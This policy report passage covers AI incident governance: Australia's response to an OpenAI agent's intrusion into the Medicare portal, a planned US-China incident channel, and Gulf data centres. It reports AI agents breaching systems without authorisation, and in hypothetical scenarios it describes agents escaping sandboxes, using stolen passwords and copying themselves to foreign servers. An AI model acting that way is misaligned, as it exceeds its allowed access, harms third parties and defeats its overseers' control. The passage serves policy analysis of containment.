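Albanese announced mandatory AI standards in July, two months before he learned of the agent in the Medicare portal. *Australian AI Update*, from the law firm White & Case, describes this as a reversal of the government's earlier voluntary approach. Albanese's July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, dealt mainly with jobs, copyright and the land, power and water that data centres use. He promised that large new data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. He did not propose that developers report dangerous behaviour by their models or let in outside evaluators.

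The breach put those duties on the agenda. The joint committee, which parliament had set up in August with members from both main parties, sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts within leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This condition would make use of Australia's position as a possible host state.

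On 10 November the government announced duties that would apply to every frontier AI company wishing to operate in Australia. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards

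According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

The announcement therefore relies mainly on Australia's power as a market state. If "operate" includes selling subscriptions, the duties would cover OpenAI even if it never used an Australian data centre. Because the announcement refers to all stages of development, the duties could also cover internal tests like the one in June, which the EU's AI Act may exempt. But the government has not published a draft bill or said which models would count as frontier models or what timeframe it means by "rapidly".

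The same day, ministers accepted all 18 recommendations from government agencies' review of the breach. One was to consider reporting deadlines for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system's developers did not intend. The agencies also proposed exploring legal protections to encourage companies to report near misses. Such protections would matter for cases like the failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare, which a company would not have to report under a rule that covers only completed breaches.

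Another recommendation was to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It is unclear whether the June breach broke any existing Australian law. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

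### The final report and laboratories that train offshore

The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, contains 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the committee's plan for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. Companies would also face clear deadlines for reporting incidents. Government agencies would get early access to frontier models trained in Australia.

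The requirements for evaluators and incident reports are therefore meant to cover frontier laboratories in general, while early access depends on training in Australia. The committee also wants a licence for infrastructure such as large data centres. In principle, a licence could connect these requirements, because the government could refuse one to a site whose main customer would not admit evaluators. The report does not propose this. Its licence would cover power, water, location and community benefits, and the report does not specify who would need one or who would issue it.

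The committee suggests that laboratories that train abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related bodies. For example, an American laboratory might admit evaluators from an American institute, and Australia would accept their findings. Companies would not have to host a separate team for every country where they sell a model, and Australia would not need to find enough experts to send.

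This route would leave Australia relying on another government's institute for the most sensitive information. The American centre tests models with the companies' agreement, so it may have only the access they choose to give. An institute would also need permission to share its findings with a foreign government. The committee recorded evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can limit Australia's access to advanced models, even those from close allies. The EU had that problem when it tried to test Anthropic's Mythos.

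The committee also proposes that a regulator should not be able to base a penalty on information that a company was required to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. The regulator could still investigate independently and penalise the company on the evidence it found. This would give companies less reason to hide an incident, but in a case like the Medicare breach, almost all the useful evidence would come from the company, and the regulator might struggle to build a case without it.

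None of this is law yet. The government plans to publish more details of its standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce a bill in 2027. The committee's recommendations are not binding. OpenAI's promise to notify the victim immediately if it finds another breach of an Australian website is voluntary.

### What a prospective host can withhold

Australia can refuse the planned data centres, delay them or attach conditions to their approval. It can also approve them faster. Austrade, the government's trade and investment agency, promotes the same standards to investors in its notice *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* as a way to get clearer rules and faster approvals. The federal government shares this power with state and local authorities, which have their own planning processes that the standards are supposed to complement.

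Albanese was only partly right when he argued in July that Australia had to set its terms at once because it could not reopen negotiations after companies had built whatever they wanted. A finished data centre cannot move, so its owner would have strong reasons to accept new conditions rather than close. But OpenAI and Anthropic would be customers of data centres that other companies develop. Those developers would bear much of the cost of a closure, while the AI companies could look for capacity elsewhere once their contracts allowed it. The government's best chance to bind the AI companies themselves is therefore before approval, and it would have to write their duties into the approval or the licence.

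Neither company needs Australia to keep training. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and a company that lost a site in Sydney could rent or build in another country and still serve Australian customers from there. It would lose time and some capacity, which matters to companies that are short of chips and power, but it would escape any condition that applied only to training in Australia.

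This limits what Australia can ask for as a host. Early access for security agencies makes Australia a slightly less attractive place to train, and if the agencies demand too much, companies will train elsewhere and the agencies will lose that access. Duties that apply to everyone who operates in the Australian market avoid this problem, because a company can't escape them by moving its machines. But they give Australia less leverage than the EU has, because Australia's market, with fewer than 30 million people, is much smaller.

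Refusing a data centre would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal either. Even if the agent had run on Australian soil, officials could not have identified it without OpenAI's help. Approval is useful mainly because the government can exchange it for information. Several Australian security agencies have argued for local training because they believe it would give the government "access and influence" over leading AI systems.

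### Investment and copyright

The companies know that the government wants the investment. *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026), the September consultation paper from the prime minister's department, says that Australia "cannot afford to forgo" data centre investment and calls it essential to national security and business productivity. The department also hopes that Australia can become the infrastructure partner for its region. Having said this publicly, the government will find it hard to convince OpenAI that it would rather lose a data centre than give up on evaluators.

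Public wariness of AI makes a refusal more believable. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports an August survey by JWS Research in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The survey was taken before the public knew about the Medicare breach, which involved one of the country's most trusted institutions. Albanese has told the companies that they need a "social licence", or public acceptance, and cited the US midterm elections as evidence. Kwon's trip to Sydney and OpenAI's offer of an Australian task force suggest that the company takes public acceptance seriously, though Altman declined to appear.

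Reporting rules will probably not need much bargaining, because both companies told the committee they would support them. Both had also promised in September to accept embedded evaluators of some kind. But agreeing in principle commits them to little while Australia has not settled how quickly they must report, what the evaluators may see or how large the penalties will be.

The harder dispute is over copyright. Australian law requires AI companies to negotiate licences before they use protected work to train models in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee in writing that the law would have to change to encourage local data centres and training. Australian rights holders reply that the law works well and that the companies have already used their work overseas without consent. Media reports suggested the government was considering an "opt out" rule, under which a company could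 use a work unless its owner objected. Kate Gilchrist of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation told the committee that owners could not search the whole internet for sites where they needed to object.

Looser copyright rules are one of the few things Australia could offer that the companies have specifically asked for, so the government could trade them for evaluator access and early access to models. But writers, musicians and news organisations would lose some copyright protection for a security benefit that the whole country shared. Albanese also made such a trade difficult for himself in July by saying that training on Australian work without the artist's control was theft.

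As a compromise, the committee wants companies that train models in Australia to pay for local content and negotiate with rights holders they can identify, but it does not expressly recommend that they obtain permission first. In a dissenting report, Senator Pocock argued that companies should have to seek permission and that parliament should leave copyright law unchanged for three years while the government enforces it.

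If Australia does not change its copyright law, and the companies meant it when they said they needed a change, they may use Australian data centres only to run finished models, or build none there. The condition on early access would then apply to no company. Australia could still rely on the proposed duties for companies that sell there, but only if parliament passes them and the regulator can enforce them against a company whose engineers and records are in California.

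## The incident channel between the United States and China

An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. Australia had no such channel with the United States in June 2026, and it learned of an AI agent in its Medicare portal from an email OpenAI sent to a public inbox. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel between themselves. The channel would connect the two governments best placed to stop an incident at its source, but each has published only a sentence about it.

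### What the two governments agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials had held one earlier round in Geneva in May 2024, but that dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security at talks before Xi's return visit in September.

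ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the result. The White House said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The version from China's State Council was almost identical, but it used "AI" throughout instead of "SI" and said the next exchange would take place "in" November rather than "by" November.

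The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump's officials use the term for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. The difference in wording could still cause trouble if an American official argued that the term covered only the most advanced models and that a less advanced one did not call for a warning.

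In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, and would set up a direct line to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date for the line and no details of how officials would handle an alert.

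It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. The governments may have counted it as the exchange, but it also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, which left little time for alert procedures.

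After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his account alongside that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. According to VOA, neither government put the military understanding in a written statement, so the public has only one American official's summary of it, which does not define a "major" action. By contrast, Xi and President Joe Biden publicly affirmed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on AI safety in Shenzhen, but Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks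 does not support so definite a claim.

### What the agreement leaves open

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents call for a warning, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after a warning. Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had drafted possible answers in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* before the September summit. The table compares their proposal with the official statements.

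| Question | Official statements | Karson and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents? | Serious ones involving either country's models | Sudden events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response |
| How fast? | Promptly | Faster than diplomatic cables and existing hotlines |
| To whom? | Not stated | The State Department and the federal testing centre; the Chinese foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration |
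| With what evidence? | Not stated | Technical facts on a shared form, without attribution or intelligence |
| What must the recipient do? | Not stated | Nothing enforceable |

Karson and Koh set a high threshold for alerts. It would have excluded the Medicare breach, and the attack on Hugging Face would have been borderline because it did not clearly need a large-scale response. A high threshold prevents a flood of minor alerts, but it also means that officials might use the line for the first time in an emergency, so Karson and Koh want them to use it regularly for routine exchanges.

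They would also handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. In the first hours of an attack, however, the victim often can't tell whether a government is behind it. An official in Beijing who sees an unexplained intrusion from American IP addresses would not know whether to use this channel.

Bessent's description covers each country's own models, which leaves another gap for models from third countries. A 2024 Lawfare article describes a hypothetical case in which China learns that an AI system from a third country's laboratory is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and Beijing might then need to reach Washington within minutes. Under a rule that covered only the two countries' own models, neither government would have committed to passing on that warning.

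### What each government can stop

The United States and China host more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, and are home to most of the leading developers, so in most incidents one of the two governments can reach the company or the machines directly. The US government would still depend largely on the developer's consent. The Chinese government has broader authority over its companies, but it cannot recall open-weight models they have already published.

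Each government may also need the other's help. If an American agent copied itself to a rented server in Shanghai, that copy would keep running even if the developer shut down all its machines in California. Chinese officials could disconnect the server once they knew its address. The American government would then have a selfish reason to warn China quickly, as the first step in a joint containment.

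The American government would be more tempted to stay silent if the developer had already stopped the agent and the victim had noticed nothing. A useful warning explains how the agent got in, which may reveal what the model can do. Under Trump's June executive order, American agencies are developing a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and officials worry that publishing its thresholds would expose what they know about cyberattack and defence. A warning that described the agent's methods in too much detail could expose the same kind of information. If the agent had used an unknown software flaw, American intelligence might also prefer to keep it secret.

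The government that sends a warning also admits that a company under its authority lost control of a system. The other side could demand compensation, publicise the admission or cite it to argue for restrictions on that company. It might not even believe the warning. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that mistrustful governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The other side might also believe a false warning, since a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent.

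A government's decision to warn the other therefore depends partly on whether it expects the other to find out anyway. If it thinks being caught in silence would do it four times as much harm as giving a warning, it gains by staying silent whenever it puts the chance of discovery below one in four. Services Australia might never have found the agent in the Medicare portal by itself, so in a similar case between the United States and China, a government would be strongly tempted to stay silent. Karson and Koh's voluntary channel, with no attribution and no enforceable commitments, would make a warning less harmful to the government that gives it but would not make discovery more likely.

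New American chip rules may give Chinese companies another reason to hide incidents. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If an agent escaped from machines that a Chinese company rented in South-East Asia, a full account would identify those machines, and the company might lose access to them.

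### An escaped agent, from first alert to foreign ministry

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an unreleased agent when an alarm for unusual network traffic goes off. It is 9 p.m. on Tuesday in California and 1 p.m. on Wednesday in Beijing. The agent has left its sandbox and used a stolen password to enter the scheduling system of a container port in Ningbo, to look for shipping data it needed for its task.

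The laboratory's engineers first have to recognise that the alarm means an agent has escaped. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. This laboratory shuts the agent down within six hours, but the agent has left a program running on the port's computers, and only someone in Ningbo can remove it.

The company then has to notify the federal government, as the Super Intelligence Force expects, but its lawyers want more facts first. They call federal officials six hours after the shutdown, at noon on Wednesday, Washington time.

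Several agencies now have a stake in the case. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre, can interpret the agent's transcripts but cannot decide what happens next. The National Security Agency wants no one to tell China until it knows how the agent got in. The Treasury leads the dialogue with Beijing, and the State Department has the diplomatic channels. If the White House takes another six hours to decide, the message will reach the Chinese foreign ministry at 7 a.m. on Thursday, 18 hours after the first alarm.

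The ministry has few people who can assess the warning, so it forwards the warning to the Cyberspace Administration, which has to find the right engineers in Ningbo. By then the port may have noticed the intrusion and reported it to the police or the state security ministry as an American attack. The warning therefore has to contain details the port can check itself, such as the time of entry, the account used and the addresses the agent connected from.

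Those details would show whose agent it was, but they would not prove that the escape was an accident. The best evidence for that is in the transcripts of the agent's reasoning, but these are among the laboratory's most sensitive records, and the US government would probably refuse to send them. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the Americans, which would be easier if the same officials on both sides had already exchanged messages about smaller incidents.

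### What companies tell their governments

The 18-hour schedule depends on the laboratory telling its government about the incident. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, who works on AI policy, identify this as the weak point. They argue that neither government currently receives from its own companies the information that the channel would carry, so even willing diplomats would have little to send.

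On the American side, they point to the lack of a federal reporting law and to the White House Accord, which does not require companies to notify a regulator. They add that the Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding. They put the federal testing centre's current annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

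Asia Society describes a related problem inside both governments, the "expertise-authority gap". Power over advanced models usually lies with officials who lack expertise, rather than with those who understand the models best. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the American testing centre, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Treasury has much more influence with the president, but Bessent's staff is small and the department has little background in AI.

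Karson and Koh agree that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start the channel anyway, because negotiating it will take time and AI is advancing fast. The two governments could work on the channel and their domestic reporting at the same time. They could test the channel and agree on a form for reports using incidents that are already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face, before either has a working reporting law.

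### China's side of the line

China has more rules for its developers than the United States does. Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main internet regulator, recently required controls on models' behaviour, ways to trace models, security tests, and safeguards against system vulnerabilities and loss of control. According to Karson and Koh, the national emergency plan has also listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics since 2025. They add that Xi has repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

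Lee and Hedlin write that Beijing does not face the political obstacles to regulation that Washington does. No party in China's legislature would block new rules, but reports of incidents may still travel slowly. A company that reports a loss of control to a powerful regulator may lose permission to release its next model, and an official who passes the report upwards may have to explain why nobody prevented the incident.

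Authority over AI in China is also divided. The Cyberspace Administration shares it with the industry ministry, the science ministry and the economic planner, the National Development and Reform Commission. The police, the state security ministry and the armed forces have their own interests in an incident, and the foreign ministry would probably speak for China abroad. In the earlier AI talks, the Cyberspace Administration and the economic ministries had only supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

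None of these bodies is a central testing institute for advanced models. Lee and Hedlin say that some agencies lack technical skill and that many of the most experienced people work in private research institutes, which cannot demand a company's models or inspect its internal records. An American warning might therefore reach an official who could order a company to act but could not judge the evidence. To warn the United States, the Cyberspace Administration would depend on the company's explanation of what its model had done.

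Officials from the regulator and the planning commission have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Beijing has the most control over an open-weight model before it is released. Lee and Hedlin suggest building on a framework from the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia, which sorts models into green, yellow and red. The developer can publish a green model in full, releases a yellow one in stages or keeps its weights on the developer's own servers while evaluators study them, and holds back a red one for review. If regulators adopted something similar, they would at least have a file on a model before anyone had to warn Washington about it.

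### The hotline of 1963

The best-known precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. The two governments used teleprinters, which sent written text, because a leader might misunderstand a spoken remark or answer it too hastily. Operators tested the link every hour.

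In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an American attack on Egypt. A warning about the agent in Ningbo would have the same purpose.

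But Johnson knew where his planes were going because he commanded them, whereas a president warning Beijing about an escaped agent would be passing on what a company had told him. The company might not yet know what the agent had done or whether any copies remained. Johnson could also call the planes back, but the sender of a warning about an agent may have to ask the recipient to help stop it, which requires engineers as well as leaders at both ends.

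The United States and China already have a hotline, but Karson and Koh write that Chinese officials left calls unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. Karson and Koh would have civilian agencies run the AI channel so that such disputes are less likely to disrupt it. It would still be vulnerable because Bessent handles it alongside trade, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

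### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a closer match in subject because it deals with accidents. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments completed the convention within five months. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect their safety. The state must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both the United States and China have joined the convention.

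The convention covers several questions that the September agreement leaves open, but most of its solutions depend on the physics of radiation. Other countries can measure fallout, so a government that hides a large release will probably be found out. Sweden had its own instruments in 1986, whereas Australia depended on OpenAI's records. An AI channel can include the same duty to notify, but governments could ignore it more easily because other countries are less likely to detect a hidden incident.

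A nuclear reactor is in one place, and the state that licenses it has to give the warning, whereas an AI agent may run on computers in a different country from its developer. Bessent's rule, which makes each government responsible for its own models, would settle which government has to give the warning in that case. It would not cover an open-weight model that someone else had altered and launched, since the developer might not know about the attack.

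The convention also protects any member state that an accident might affect, while the American and Chinese governments have only promised to warn each other. Even if their channel had worked perfectly, Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI's email. The September agreement has no counterpart to the atomic energy agency, which can pass a warning on to everyone else.

The convention is weaker than its reputation in that it does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may do so voluntarily. The United States and China could likewise agree fairly soon to report laboratory accidents but leave out military systems, which each probably fears most in the other's hands.

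### A first step or a gesture

Supporters of the channel mostly make modest claims for it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks. Lee and Hedlin call the channel a small step in the right direction. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries regularly exchange information on assessing and reducing risks, without bargaining over concessions, and postpone limits on model releases until there is more trust.

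There is some evidence that incident channels between the United States and China can last. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren point to the agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. In their view, these talks continue when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. They propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Reviews would give each side a reason to keep records and, over time, show whether the other's warnings had been accurate.

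Asia Society is more doubtful. It argues that leaders who endorse talks without building institutions to run them get "a channel rather than a process", and cites the Geneva dialogue as an example. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two governments have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

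Domestic politics in both countries also limits what the channel can become. Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators suggested that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). Both governments can accept a voluntary channel because it commits them to very little. A duty to hand over evidence or to stop a model on request would be much harder to defend to their domestic audiences.

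The two governments have so far agreed on a channel in name only, as critics say, but the case for a narrow version does not depend on trust. If an American AI agent were loose in a Chinese port's computers, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was not an attack, and Beijing would want the address of every infected machine. Both would gain from a working channel even if each went on hiding its less visible incidents. Each government would need to name an office, staff it around the clock and send test messages, none of which requires a treaty or reveals what a model can do. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could announce the two offices.

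## American chips in Gulf data centres

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres with American chips. Some of the American models that the planned channel with China would cover will soon run there. If one of those models caused an incident in the Gulf, the United States would be the home state and the main supplier state. The host would be a Gulf government, which would control the land, the electricity and, at the largest site, probably the company that owns the chips.

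### Planned and running capacity

The UAE-US AI Campus, a site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi, has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), which news reports often give as the size of the Emirati project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The later phases were still only plans in October, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

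Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that Stargate UAE had no capacity running on 23 November. Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts (MW) to open in December and the full gigawatt at the start of 2028. Its latest satellite image was a year old, but El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* also describes the first 200 MW as almost finished. Those 200 MW would power the equivalent of about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 1.5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, but it could run thousands of copies of a large model.

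Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the site. The partners announced in 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the Emirati government would not have to overcome objections from the owner in an emergency.

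Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of Humain, the national AI company, and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain wants 3 GW of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Its firm plans, as described in EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), are much smaller. They include up to 84 MW of Nvidia chips, 50 MW of which is set aside for an American customer that Humain has not named.

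Smaller systems already run in the region. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists an Abu Dhabi government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips as operational.

| Project | Owner | Customers | Planned size | Progress in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI | 1 GW | First 200 MW due in December |
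| Abu Dhabi government cloud | Abu Dhabi government, with Oracle as operator | Public bodies and regulated industries | Over 4,000 chips | Running |
| Humain's Nvidia programme | Humain | Humain's own cloud; an unnamed American company | 84 MW | First 14 MW due by the end of the year |
| Neom campus, first phase | DataVolt | Nebius, a Dutch-based cloud company (preliminary deal) | 360 MW | 100 MW under construction, opening from late 2027 |

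### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Banking, payment and food delivery services failed. In September, some AWS services in the region were still not working properly.

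*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes the strikes as possibly the first time anyone has targeted data centres in a war. It adds that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. Businesses with no part in the war lost service because they rented machines in the same buildings.

The fire at one Emirati site also showed how quickly a host can switch off foreign machines. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* describes an AWS report that the fire department had cut power to the building and its generators, and that the company was waiting for permission to restore it. The firefighters did this without invoking a licence or treaty, because they had a reason to cut the power and access to the switch.

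In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The UAE has since been reworking the plan for the 5 GW campus, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The later phases will probably become a network of smaller sites around the country, some underground, with air defences and backup power and cooling. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

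Those changes would make the sites safer from missiles but slower to shut down in an AI incident. Officials might have to reach several buildings at once, and cutting the grid connection would not stop machines with their own generators. The government could reduce this problem by fitting every site with a manual shutdown that also stops machines running on backup power.

### The export licences and their conditions

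In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approvals depend on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors compliance. The statement does not list the requirements. Mohammed Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, 2026) urged the department to publish them so that companies would know what to build.

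The licences are part of a wider deal. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology.

The first approvals cover a small part of what the Gulf companies plan. Soliman estimates that a 1 GW site needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 MW, or a third of the block due to open in December. Epoch AI cites reports of an agreement that would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year. Either way, the companies will need repeated American approvals.

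The November 2026 rule on remote access, which China objected to, also lets the US government regulate chips after delivery. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give companies with a Chinese parent company access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

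National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if a data centre changes who uses them. Suppliers must ask data centres who owns their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that renting machines to train a model for a restricted company can require a licence.

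A data centre that was already serving such customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The Commerce Department can also put offenders on its Entity List. American suppliers then need a licence to ship to them, and applications are usually refused. The department has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions. These penalties could badly damage G42's business, but they would not shut down chips already running in Abu Dhabi.

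The legal basis for the new rule is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity, unlike shipping chips, was outside its export regulations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A foreign data centre could raise both points in court.

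The published rules are designed to keep computing power from China and other restricted countries, and are poorly suited to AI incidents. An OpenAI agent that escaped from a machine in Abu Dhabi and attacked a hospital would not breach the remote-access rule, because OpenAI is an American customer. The unpublished licence conditions may cover such a case. The 750-chip limit is meant to prevent large-scale training, so a restricted company could stay below it and still run twenty or more copies of a large model.

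### An escaped agent in Abu Dhabi

Suppose OpenAI is testing an agent at Stargate UAE in spring 2027. The agent leaves its sandbox on a Friday night and starts changing customer records at an electricity company in India.

OpenAI would probably know first. Once its staff in California understood what was happening, they could end the process and revoke the agent's passwords within minutes. Oracle, as joint operator, could isolate the machines OpenAI was using. Khazna could disconnect a hall or cut its power, and the Emirati authorities could order it to do so or cut off the whole site.

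The US government could press OpenAI to stop the agent but would depend on the company's cooperation. The Emirati government could more easily get G42 to cooperate, since the UAE's national security adviser controls the company. But like any host, it would need OpenAI or Oracle to tell it which machines to disconnect.

The logs would also be spread across several companies. OpenAI would have the transcripts, Oracle would have the records of which machines OpenAI was using, and the Indian company would have the traces of the intrusion. American courts could demand OpenAI's and Oracle's records even if the companies stored them in Abu Dhabi. But G42 is Emirati, so American investigators would probably have to ask for its records through the UAE government.

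Containment would be harder if G42 had launched the agent itself, using an open-weight model on its own chips. Unless Oracle ran those machines, no American company could stop the agent remotely. The US government would have to persuade Abu Dhabi to act, even though the chips were American and exported under a US licence.

### If the two governments disagree

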